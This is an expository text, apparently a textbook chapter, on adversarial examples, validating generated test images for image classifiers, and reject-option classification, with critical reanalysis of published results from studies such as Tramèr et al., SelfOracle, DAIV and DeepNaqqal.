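A norm bound is an upper limit, ε, on the size of a change Δ to an input, measured by a norm such as ‖Δ‖₂ or ‖Δ‖∞. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, says that neither norm models human perception perfectly, but that a bound on either defines exactly what an attacker may do.

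Small changes are also worth studying because their effects can add up across many pixels. Suppose the gap between a network's raw scores for 3 and 5 depends on each pixel with a weight of 0.05. Changing one pixel by 0.1 moves the gap by only 0.005. If an attacker changes all 784 pixels by 0.1, each in the direction that favours the 5, the gap moves by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. This multiplies the ratio of the 5's softmax probability to the 3's by about 50, although a person would barely notice the change to the image.

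The norms don't match how people perceive changes to an image. The next table compares three changes to an image of a 3. The second is based on an example from Tramèr and colleagues, who turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The figures assume that each of these pixels switches completely between black and white, and the 80 pixels in the last row are a guess at how many a small shift might change.

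| Change | ‖Δ‖₀ | ‖Δ‖₂ | ‖Δ‖∞ | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 | A slightly grainy 3 |
| 20 pixels switch between black and white | 20 | 4.5 | 1 | A 5 |
| The 3 moves sideways, switching 80 pixels | 80 | 8.9 | 1 | The same 3 |

Moving the 3 is a larger change than turning it into a 5 under the first two norms, and an equal change under the third. So any bound on one of these norms that allows the moved 3 also allows the 5.

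Some definitions, such as the one in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), call an altered input an adversarial example only if it has the same true class as the original. That work also includes an extra label for nonsensical input. But nobody can compute the true class of an arbitrary image, so most experiments only limit the size of the change and assume the label hasn't changed.

### Changing the digit within the bound

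Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tested this assumption by looking for the opposite kind of mistake. They wanted small changes that make people see a different digit while the classifier keeps its old answer. The same five researchers, with Tramèr as first author, extended the work in 2020 and gave a formal definition. An altered image x* is an invariance-based adversarial example for an image x if

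f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier's answer, O is the label people give, and ⊥ means that no class applies. The classifier must also have been right about x. The ⊥ condition excludes scribbles, so the classifier's mistake is on an image that people can read.

Protecting a program against small changes to an image can make it miss changes that alter what the image shows. In the extreme case, a program answers "3" to every image. No change to an image can alter its answer, but it is useless. Jacobsen and colleagues give a more realistic case, in which a program first rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1). If each pixel may change by up to 0.4, a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6. Rounding undoes both changes, so the program's answer stays the same. But somebody can also use the 0.4 to draw faint grey strokes that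 turn a 1 into a 4. People see the 4, while the program rounds the strokes away and answers 1.

If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn any digit into the same plain grey square. A classifier whose output stayed the same under every allowed change would have to classify that square as both a 3 and a 5.

### What people saw

To find changes of only a few pixels, the researchers wrote a program that works like this:

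1. Start with an MNIST test image, say an 8.
2. Search the training images of other digits for the one closest to it, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. Suppose this is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 and group them into clusters.
4. Try each combination of clusters on the 8, and let a generative network choose the result that looks most like a real digit.

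The last two steps halved the size of the change on average, because many differences between two handwritten digits don't affect which digit each one is. In the example, one of three clusters was enough to turn the 8 into a 3. The median successful change was 25 pixels, or 3% of the image.

When the change to each pixel was limited, a simpler program blended the original image towards another digit as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An altered image was supposed to count as a success if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit. The table gives the published rates.

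| Limit | Maker | Images in which people saw a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | Program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Researcher | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Researcher | 88% |

The first two rates are probably a little high. For the few-pixel images, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 with a new digit, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 images. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. For the limit of 0.3, its text gives 14 where the table has 21. The higher figures may include images for which the most common answer changed but fewer than 70% of the judges agreed.

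The assumption fails either way. All the judges gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the new answers. The 18 images on which the judges did not agree are not good examples of either the old digit or a new one, and under the strict definition they are outside the validity domain. Only 34 of the 100 few-pixel images clearly kept their class.

With a limit of 0.3 per pixel, people still clearly saw the original digit in 74 of 100 images, although the program was trying to change it. Faint noise from a test generator has much less effect, as DLFuzz's results on MNIST showed. But the experiment shows that limiting the size of a change doesn't guarantee that the digit stays the same, because the same limit allows both harmless noise and a new stroke.

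### Do robust classifiers miss the change?

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several classifiers on the successful images. An ordinary network gave 80% of the few-pixel images the new label that people gave them, whereas networks with some protection against small changes did so for 27% to 58%. The fairest comparison uses the limit of 0.3 per pixel, for which one of the networks had been trained. That network classified none of the 21 images as the new digit, while the ordinary one classified 7 that way.

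The comparison with ordinary networks is weaker than it looks. In the 2019 paper, the ordinary network agreed with people on only 54% of the few-pixel images and on none of the others, so some protected networks did as well or slightly better. The later paper apparently used a better ordinary network. Stronger evidence comes from networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained in the same way but with different limits on the changes they should ignore. The higher the limit, the less often a network detected that the digit had changed.

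One network came with a proof that, for at least 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move its answer away from the correct label. On the 100 images from the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but it matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network will keep its answer, which is wrong for many of these images because people no longer give them the original label.

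Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such a network can do well on the ordinary test set because MNIST is too tidy to expose the problem. Its digits are centred and upright, and hardly any are halfway between two classes, so a network can learn shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST, and faint changes don't affect it, but people don't recognise an 8 that way. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, though those trained to ignore large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

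Using pixel distance also has a theoretical limit. In the earlier table, the nearest 5 was 20 pixels from the original 3, and the moved 3 was 80 pixels away. A network that keeps its answer for every change of up to 80 pixels must therefore get the 5 wrong, while one that keeps it only for changes below 20 pixels may still fail on the moved 3. A better measure of distance would put every 3 closer to the original than any 5. A program could then classify all digits perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification problem.

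Photographs have the same problem in principle. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has the same ‖Δ‖₂ as random noise that nobody can see. This happens wherever the object is small, because covering it changes few pixels. In 2020 no network could resist changes of that size in large photographs, so the effect on classifiers was hard to observe. But researchers had begun to train networks on the small photographs in CIFAR-10 to ignore changes of 32/255 per pixel, although changes of 25/255 could already fool people.

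### What later work found

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to train a digit classifier against both kinds of mistake. They tested it on images altered slightly without changing the digit, and on the handmade images from the 2020 study.

| Training | Ordinary digits | Altered, same digit | Altered, new digit |
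|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| With changes that keep the digit | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| With both kinds of change | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on changes that keep the digit made the classifier worse at noticing when a change produced a new digit, as the earlier work predicted. Training on both kinds of change gave a compromise, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often each kind occurs. With equal numbers of each, training on both gives 75.0% accuracy, compared with 73.4% for the second row and 40.0% for the first. Rauter and colleagues calculate that training on both is the best of the three options only when between 43% and 90% of the altered images show a new digit. These figures come from one small network and 100 test images of each kind, and the results fluctuated during training.

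Rauter and colleagues also found, more importantly for testers, that developers can ruin a working classifier by retraining it on supposed failures without checking the labels. The 500 training images came from the 2020 program, which often labeled them wrongly, so the researchers had ten people relabel them. Retraining the ordinary classifier with the program's labels cut its accuracy on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, while retraining with the people's labels cut it only to 95.0%.

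*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large changes to ImageNet photographs that leave a model's answer the same. According to the paper, researchers have compared people and models on many kinds of distorted images, but not on images changed in this way. So it is unclear how far the results for digits apply to current photograph classifiers.

### A contest that allows any image

If a size limit can't guarantee the label, one alternative is to drop the limit and have people check every image. Brown and colleagues proposed a public contest that did this in 2018. They chose the task of telling birds from bicycles because people can do it reliably and classifiers could already do it on ordinary photographs. An image entered the dataset only if every judge agreed that it obviously showed one or the other.

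Defenders would submit a classifier that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". To qualify, it would have to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images, so it couldn't abstain every time. Attackers would get the complete program and could submit any picture. They would break the defence with a single image that every judge saw as an unambiguous bird and the classifier called a "bicycle", or the reverse. The first defence to survive for 90 days would earn half the prize money. The table applies these rules to some invented cases.

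| Image | Judges | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bicycle made of fruit | All say bicycle | Bird | Defence broken |
| A bicycle made of fruit | All say bicycle | Abstain | Defence survives |
| A bird sitting on a bicycle | Ambiguous | Bird | Attack doesn't count |
| A shoe | Neither | Bird | Attack doesn't count |

These rules require inputs to be valid in the strict sense, but not realistic. They avoid the disputes over labels that spoil many automatic tests, because nobody can win with an image that no longer belongs to its class. However, people must look at every attack, and Brown and colleagues planned to limit each team to ten a day.

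The contest would measure whether anyone can find a mistake, rather than how many mistakes to expect in use. One misclassified fruit bicycle breaks a defence, even if no user will ever submit one. That standard makes sense against attackers, who can repeat a mistake once they have found it, but it is of little use for judging a system that nobody wants to attack. The allowance for abstaining would also create a lot of work in ordinary use. A classifier that abstained on 20% of a million inputs would leave 200,000 for people to sort. And as the last row shows, the rules don't penalize a classifier for failing to refuse invalid images, so one that confidently called every shoe a bird could still win.

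### Filtering tests by image quality

Human judges are too slow to check the realism of thousands of images under hundreds of conditions. *TestifAI* leaves most of the decision about realism to the user, who picks the changes that suit the system, such as blur, brightness and zoom, and a range of severities for each. For example, the user can leave out zooms stronger than the system's camera can produce.

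The tool focuses on combinations of changes, because real images rarely differ from the training data in only one way. A program that finds lane markings may work in fog or motion blur alone but fail when both occur. The effects of different changes often aren't independent, so the tool measures how each pair interacts. If they were independent, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate changes would imply 50.4% under all three. With four changes and six severities each, including zero, there are 1,296 combinations. The tool runs only the 171 that involve at most two changes and trains a small model to predict the accuracy for the rest.

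Some combinations damage the images so badly that a wrong answer does not indicate a flaw in the classifier. To filter these out, the tool gives each combination a quality score. For images, this is the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares a set of altered images with the unaltered ones and is lower when the two sets are more alike. For text, a different score measures how well the meaning is preserved. The tool can predict these scores for untested combinations the same way it predicts accuracy. A user who asks how the classifier performs at high blur and medium brightness, for example, can set a limit on the score, and the tool excludes every combination that exceeds it.

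In one of the image tasks, the developers judged by eye that images were generally acceptable up to a KID of about 0.06. Two versions of the same picture had equal total severity, but one had a KID of 0.043 and looked valid, while the other had a KID of 0.088 and probably wasn't valid. Some combinations of changes stayed within the limit even at a total severity of 14 out of 20. KID is therefore a better filter than rejecting severe changes, which would discard many readable images.

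A KID limit is still a rough filter. Images with equal scores can differ in how readable they are, and some with worse scores are easier to identify than others with better ones. This may be partly because KID describes a whole set of images, so a limit accepts or rejects every image with a given combination of changes, including both a thick digit that stays readable when blurred and a thin one that doesn't. For two of the five tasks, the predicted scores were also wrong by about 0.1 on average, which is more than the limit of 0.06 itself. If a task needs a limit that low, the tester should measure the scores instead of predicting them.

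The filter also doesn't account for how often each condition occurs. The tool reports a plain average over the remaining combinations, so heavy fog with strong blur counts as much as a slight loss of brightness. To estimate how often users will see mistakes, a tester would have to weight each combination by its frequency, as in the calculation for the paper forms.

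## Can software judge whether a test image is valid?

A validator is a program that judges whether a generated test image is valid, so that people don't have to look at every one. The most accurate validator so far was trained on people's judgments and agrees with them on 98% of generated MNIST digits. But people accept 96% of those digits as valid, so a program that accepted every digit would agree with them almost as often.

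### Rebuilding the image

Two of the earliest validators, SelfOracle and DAIV, use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier under test. Because the autoencoder has learned to compress and rebuild only images like its training data, it should copy an ordinary 5 well and a shoe badly. The difference between an image and its copy is the reconstruction error. Both validators reject an image if the copy is too poor, but they differ in how they measure this and how they set their thresholds.

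Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe SelfOracle, which they built to warn a self-driving car of unfamiliar conditions. It averages the squared differences between the pixels:

error = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is a pixel value in the image, x′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the copy, and N is the number of pixel values. SelfOracle calculates this error for each training image and fits a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long right tail, to the results. The tester picks a false-alarm rate, the share of normal images they are willing to reject. SelfOracle sets the threshold so that this share of the area under the curve lies above it.

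In one example from the SelfOracle paper, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 0.065, and a rate of 0.01% raises it to about 0.086. The tester can therefore control how many normal images SelfOracle rejects, but not how many invalid images it accepts, which increases as the threshold rises.

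Dola and colleagues used a program called DAIV to measure how invalid images inflate coverage. Its autoencoder gives an expected value μ and a spread σ for each pixel, and DAIV calculates how probable the actual pixels are. A pixel with value x lowers the logarithm of this probability by (x − μ)²/(2σ²), compared with a pixel that matches the expected value. If a background pixel has an expected value of 0 and a spread of 0.02, a faint grey of 0.1 lowers the logarithm by 0.01/0.0008 = 12.5, and noise can affect hundreds of pixels. In SelfOracle's formula, the same pixel adds only 0.01 to the sum. DAIV can therefore penalize faint noise much more than SelfOracle does in areas that are normally plain black.

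To set its threshold, DAIV needs an anomaly set, which contains images that are the same size as the normal ones but show other things. For handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues used the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which was 0.99. The F-measure ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the method rarely accepts anomalies and rarely rejects normal images.

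Separating clothes from digits is an easy test, however. Dola and colleagues also built a validator from a different generative model, PixelCNN++, and it too scored 0.99. But the two validators disagreed about the slightly noisy digits that DLFuzz made for each MNIST classifier, which are the images a tester needs them to judge. PixelCNN++ rejected all of these digits, while the autoencoder rejected fewer than half.

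### How often they agreed with people

In their 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella ran SelfOracle and DAIV on the generated images that their crowdworkers had judged. They set SelfOracle's false-alarm rate to 0.01%, and for ImageNet they used celebrity faces as DAIV's anomaly set. They report 78% overall agreement between the programs and the crowdworkers, which they call a good match.

That figure is an average of averages, so the 70 ImageNet images count as much as the 478 MNIST images. If every image counts equally, agreement is 76%. The next table is calculated from the published counts and adds a hypothetical validator that labels every image valid.

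| Dataset | Validator | Agreement with people | Valid images accepted | Invalid images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DAIV | 67% | 321 of 459 | 0 of 19 |
| MNIST | SelfOracle | 83% | 399 of 459 | 0 of 19 |
| MNIST | Always "valid" | 96% | 459 of 459 | 0 of 19 |
| SVHN | DAIV | 70% | 218 of 296 | 40 of 70 |
| SVHN | SelfOracle | 76% | 249 of 296 | 29 of 70 |
| SVHN | Always "valid" | 81% | 296 of 296 | 0 of 70 |
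| ImageNet | All three | 91% | 64 of 64 | 0 of 6 |

Across the three datasets, accepting every image matches people's judgments 90% of the time, compared with 81% for SelfOracle and 70% for DAIV. On MNIST, people had accepted every image that either program rejected. On SVHN, SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images generated by DeepJanus. Of those rejections, 29 were correct, but people had accepted the other 46 images. SelfOracle accepted all 65 invalid images from the other generators and datasets.

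Accuracy is a weak measure here because most images are valid. The always-valid program scores only 50% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of valid images accepted and the share of invalid images rejected. On this measure, DAIV scores 35% on MNIST and 65% on SVHN, while SelfOracle scores 43% and 63%. The two are about equally good on SVHN, but both do worse than random guessing on MNIST.

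### Grey backgrounds and meaningless photographs

The failures on MNIST come mainly from digits whose background is not fully black. The autoencoder's training images had no grey backgrounds, so it reconstructs them badly however clear the digit is. Of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people accepted, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle rejected 60. People accepted all 99 DLFuzz digits, but DAIV rejected 59 of them, while SelfOracle rejected none. The difference fits DAIV's greater sensitivity to faint noise.

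Both programs also accepted all 18 DeepXplore images that people had rejected. DAIV agreed with people on only 11% of this generator's images. DeepXplore's lighting change may have turned some of the 18 digits almost completely black. Such images are probably easy to rebuild because most of any MNIST image is black.

On ImageNet, the programs made the opposite mistake and accepted every image. ImageNet photographs contain so many textures, edges and colours that an autoencoder trained on them can rebuild almost any image made of the same elements, including some of Sinvad's images, which look like patches of different photographs put together and show no object. DAIV's anomaly set didn't help. The autoencoder also rebuilt many of its celebrity faces well, so no threshold cleanly separated them from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

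Riccio and Tonella attribute both failures to the fact that the programs measure whether an image resembles the training data, while people look at what it shows. They suggest adding slight noise to the validator's training images, which might fix the problem with grey backgrounds. They also suggest using information from people about what images mean.

### Measuring distance from a centre

An autoencoder has to reproduce details that don't affect what an image shows, such as the exact shade of the background. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, describe a method that avoids this, called DeepSVDD. A network φ turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and training moves the features of normal images towards a fixed centre c. One version of the method makes the following quantity as small as possible, along with a term that keeps the network's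 weights small:

R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²)

R is the radius of a sphere around the centre, and n is the number of training images. The sum adds a penalty for each image outside the sphere. The tester chooses ν, which limits the share of training images that can be outside. For example, if the centre is (2, 1) and the radius is 1, an image at (2.3, 1.4) has a squared distance of 0.25 and counts as valid, while an image at (5, 5) has a squared distance of 25 and counts as invalid.

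This training can produce a useless solution, in which the network sends every possible image to the centre and the sphere shrinks to a point. Ruff and colleagues prove that this can happen if training can move the centre or if the network's layers contain adjustable constants, so they fix the centre in advance and leave those constants out.

A single sphere also suits some datasets better than others. ImageNet's thousand classes form many separate clusters, so a sphere large enough to contain images of pizzas, dogs and teapots also includes much of the space between their clusters.

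### Asking a language model

A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can judge an image's validity using a written description of what counts as valid. In their 2026 study of DeepNaqqal, Maryam and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and LLaVA. Using a fixed prompt, they told each model what counted as valid for the dataset and asked for a yes-or-no decision. They left sample images out of the prompt because, in early trials, the models had repeated the samples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

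GPT-5.1 agreed with people on 78% of the MNIST images, 75% of the SVHN images and 92% of the ImageNet images. Most of the MNIST disagreements came from one generator, DLFuzz. GPT-5.1 accepted only 26% of DLFuzz's faintly noisy digits, while people accepted all of them. On MNIST images from the other four generators, GPT-5.1 agreed with people about 91% of the time.

Maryam and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on few images like MNIST's. But GPT-5.1 may also have treated a noisy background as a reason to reject a digit, since the prompt called for plausible examples of the dataset. In that case, instructing it to ignore the background might help a lot.

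GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so current models may do better. *VisionQ* (2026) tests newer models on the harder task of judging which of several image-processing programs produced the output that best meets a stated criterion. The strongest model chose correctly 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for random guessing. These models can evidently judge some fine visual differences but still make many mistakes.

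### Learning from people's answers

DeepNaqqal learns from the crowdworkers' judgments to classify images as valid or invalid. Maryam and colleagues start with VGG16, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They replace its last layers and train only the new ones. The rest of the network supplies general visual features.

Invalid images are scarce, so DeepNaqqal makes more training examples by slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring the ones it has. If it has 20 invalid images from one generator and the target is 100, it adds 80 altered copies. It keeps a copy only if the classifier under test misclassifies it, because the validator is meant to judge recorded failures.

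Maryam and colleagues used 70% of the judged images for training and the rest for testing. They added new ImageNet images and judgments, so the 2022 counts don't provide a baseline for that dataset.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal, larger network | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DeepNaqqal, smaller network | 97.2% | 76.9% | – |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
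| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Always "valid" (calculated from the 2022 counts) | 96.0% | 80.9% | Not known |

Only DeepNaqqal beats the always-valid program on MNIST, and only its larger version does so on SVHN. DAIV accepted every ImageNet image in 2022. If it accepted nearly all of them again, the always-valid program might score around 95% on ImageNet, just below DeepNaqqal's 96.1%.

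DeepNaqqal's lead on MNIST is also only a few images. About six of the roughly 143 test images are invalid. The program that calls every image valid gets those six wrong, and DeepNaqqal makes about three mistakes on average.

On SVHN the lead is larger, but DeepNaqqal still misjudges about 15 of the 110 test images. About 21 of the 110 are invalid, and the published accuracies don't show how many of those it catches. The share could be anywhere from about a quarter, if all 15 mistakes are invalid images that it accepted, to all of them, if all 15 are valid images that it rejected.

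### New generators and fewer labels

A validator is most useful if it also works on a generator whose images nobody has labelled yet. To test this, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on images from all but one generator and tested it on images from the one left out. The next table gives the SVHN results, with the always-valid figures again calculated from the 2022 counts.

| Generator left out | DeepNaqqal | Always "valid" |
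|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 86.8% | 76.5% |
| DLFuzz | 84.9% | 95.9% |
| Sinvad | 82.6% | 90.5% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepJanus | 73.7% | 60.5% |
| Average | 81.9% | 80.9% |

DeepNaqqal is more accurate than accepting every image when the images come from DeepXplore and DeepJanus, which make many invalid ones, and less accurate when they come from DLFuzz and Sinvad, which make few. On average, DeepNaqqal and accepting every image are nearly equally accurate, as they are on MNIST, at 96.0% and 95.9%. Maryam and colleagues are right that DeepNaqqal's accuracy varies less between generators than the other validators' accuracy does, but these averages don't show that it can recognise new kinds of invalid image.

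The same test helps explain why DeepSVDD came second on SVHN. For four of the five generators, its published accuracy equals the always-valid figure to the last digit, so it seems to have accepted nearly every image they generated.

Labels for images from the generator that a tester plans to use are much more useful. When Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on some of DeepJanus's SVHN images and tested it on the others, its judgments matched people's 94.4% of the time, compared with 73.7% when it had not been trained on DeepJanus images. The test sets had only about 23 images each, but the difference is large.

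When trained on a tenth of the usual data, the larger DeepNaqqal network lost about two-thirds of its lead over the always-valid program. Its accuracy fell by 1.4 points on MNIST, where it had led by 2, and by 3.3 points on SVHN, where it had led by 5. They concluded from these small drops that DeepNaqqal needs little training data. But a tenth of the MNIST training data is about 33 images, only one or two of them invalid, which is very little from which to learn what makes a digit invalid.

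### What these tests leave out

In both the 2022 study and the DeepNaqqal study, the researchers discarded images when the two judges disagreed about validity. In the 2022 study, this removed more than a quarter of the SVHN images. The reported accuracies therefore apply to fairly clear images, and nobody tested these validators on borderline ones. A tester can't remove the borderline images from a new batch before running a validator, because finding them takes two people per image.

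A validator could predict what share of people would accept an image, as Wei and colleagues' screening network did for variMNIST, because neither "valid" nor "invalid" fits an image that people disagree about. Testers could then choose a strict or lenient cut-off and check the images near it themselves.

Most of these validators also check only whether an image belongs to the domain, and a 5 that has become a clear 6 still belongs. Even a perfect validator of this kind would have kept all the valid images in the 2022 study, though about a third of them no longer showed their original class. Testers still need a way to check that the class hasn't changed.

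### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, describe a validator that refers uncertain cases to a person. They worked with SmartInside AI, a company whose software inspects power equipment for defects. The company wanted to test the software under Canadian weather conditions, so it used a diffusion model to add rain, fog and snow to 847 photographs from South Korea. In some of the edited images, a white-out hid the equipment.

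The validator, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, including pixel differences, texture and an autoencoder's reconstruction error. It works in rounds:

1. A person judges a starting set of images, for example 10% of them.
2. A simple classifier learns to predict these judgments from the 13 measures.
3. The program accepts the classifier's answers for the remaining images wherever its confidence is high enough, for example 95%.
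4. A person judges a small random batch of the images still left, and the classifier trains again with the new answers. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no images are left.

Ghobari and colleagues also tested HiL-TV on altered CIFAR-10 photographs. Their accuracy figures include the images that the person judged, which count as correct by definition, so the last column excludes those images.

| Images | Judged by a person | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the rest (calculated) |
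|---|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 19.5% | 96% | 95.0% |
| Power equipment | 43.0% | 99% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% | 94.4% |

The results for power equipment are good, especially as accepting every image as valid would have scored only 54%. The CIFAR-10 results are less useful in practice, since a tester who has judged 82% of the images might as well judge the rest. The results for each dataset also come from the best of 720 settings, which Ghobari and colleagues picked knowing the right answers, so a new user would probably do slightly worse.

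HiL-TV has the original image, so it can also learn whether an alteration changes the correct answer. The company's experts marked an altered image as invalid if, for example, a cracked insulator no longer looked cracked. However, Ghobari and colleagues also discarded the roughly 13% of power-equipment images on which their two labellers disagreed. The experiment used stored labels in place of a person's answers, so every answer was definite and correct. A real person might hesitate over many of the images that HiL-TV passes on.

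### Looking for the intended object

Sivakumar and colleagues filter their generated images with an object detector that checks directly for the intended object, such as a dragonfly. An image that no longer shows a dragonfly should fail this check, whether it shows nothing recognizable or clearly shows something else.

But the detector is itself a neural network, so it can make mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, it rejects a picture in which the dragonfly is hard to see against a turtle. If a detector misses a dragonfly that people can see, a classifier may well miss it too, so that image could be one of the most useful tests. Any validator built from a neural network might discard such valid images and make the classifier look better than it is. Testers can check for this by looking at a random sample of the rejected images as well as the accepted ones.

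## Can a classifier in use recognise ambiguous and invalid inputs?

A classifier's own scores are good at revealing ambiguous inputs but much worse with invalid ones. Programs that measure how far an input is from the training data have roughly the opposite strengths. A system that must handle both therefore needs at least two measurements, and even then it can't tell some cases apart.

Researchers call the component that makes these measurements a supervisor. It monitors a classifier in use and flags inputs for which nobody should trust the classifier's answer. Unlike a tester, who can drop a doubtful image from a test set, a system in use must handle every input it receives.

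The right response to a doubtful input depends on why it is doubtful. In the ultrasound example that Weiss and colleagues invented, the program should give a probability of cancer for an ambiguous scan, refer a scan with an unfamiliar implant to an expert, and reject a picture that isn't a scan. Sending the ambiguous scan to an expert would make the patient wait needlessly, and giving a probability of cancer for a picture that isn't a scan could lead somebody to act on a meaningless number.

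### When refusing costs less than answering

The standard rule for when a classifier should refuse to classify an input comes from the pattern-recognition researcher C. K. Chow. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the rule to 1957. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) analysed how errors fall as refusals rise.

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a refusal costs d. If the classifier answers with class c, it is wrong with probability 1 − P(c|x), so that is also the expected cost. The most probable class gives the lowest expected cost. The classifier should therefore refuse when even this cost is higher than d:

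1 − max P(c|x) > d, or equivalently max P(c|x) < 1 − d

With d = 0.2, one error is as bad as five refusals, so the classifier should refuse whenever its top probability is below 0.8. The table applies the rule to three images, using a digit classifier's softmax output as the probabilities.

| Image | Softmax output | Expected cost of answering | Cost of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
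| A clear 5 | 0.99 for 5 | 0.01 | 0.20 | Answer |
| A figure between 3 and 5 | 0.55 for 3, 0.45 for 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Refuse |
| A shoe | 0.97 for 8 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Answer |

The rule works well for the halfway figure but fails for the shoe. The shoe's expected loss of 0.03 is calculated from softmax probabilities, which sum to 1 across the digits even when the image is not a digit. The actual loss from answering is 1, because no digit is correct.

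The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with d = 0.2, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. The classifier only has to put each image's top probability on the correct side of 0.8. If the penalty for refusing is 0.9 or more, refusing is never better than guessing, because the top probability among ten digits is always at least 0.1.

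Some errors are often worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general rule, which is to refuse when the expected loss from the best answer exceeds the loss from refusing. Suppose a scan has a 5% probability of showing cancer, and the losses are 20 for a missed cancer, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a second scan. Answering "no cancer" has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, and answering "cancer" has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Both exceed 0.5, so the program should ask for a second scan, even though the probability of no cancer is 95%.

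Chow also showed that the refusal rate determines the error rate. For example, suppose that raising d from 0.20 to 0.22 cuts the number of refused images from 500 to 400. Each of the 100 newly answered images has an error probability between 0.20 and 0.22, so they should add about 21 errors. A developer can calculate this without labelling any images, as long as the probabilities are accurate, which they aren't if the images include shoes.

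### Refusing what is ambiguous and refusing what is new

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. A system rejects an input for ambiguity when it can't reliably identify the right label, often because the classes overlap, and for novelty when the input is too unlike the training data.

Recognising ambiguous inputs requires different information from recognising invalid ones. An ordinary classifier learns P(c|x), the probability of each class given the image, which doesn't measure how common such images are. A program that learns only P(x), how common each kind of image is, can recognise novelty but can't tell a 3 from a 5. A model of images and classes together could do both, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that such models are hard to learn when the input has many dimensions, and an MNIST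 digit has 784.

A classifier trained with an extra class for everything else can still miss inputs that differ from that class's training examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify photographs of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Nguyen and colleagues had the same problem with their eleventh class for fooling images.

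Much of the research on this problem distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for somebody who knew the true P(c|x). Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing P(c|x), and it should shrink as the training data grow. A shape halfway between a 3 and a 5 has high aleatoric uncertainty, while a scan with an unfamiliar implant has high epistemic uncertainty.

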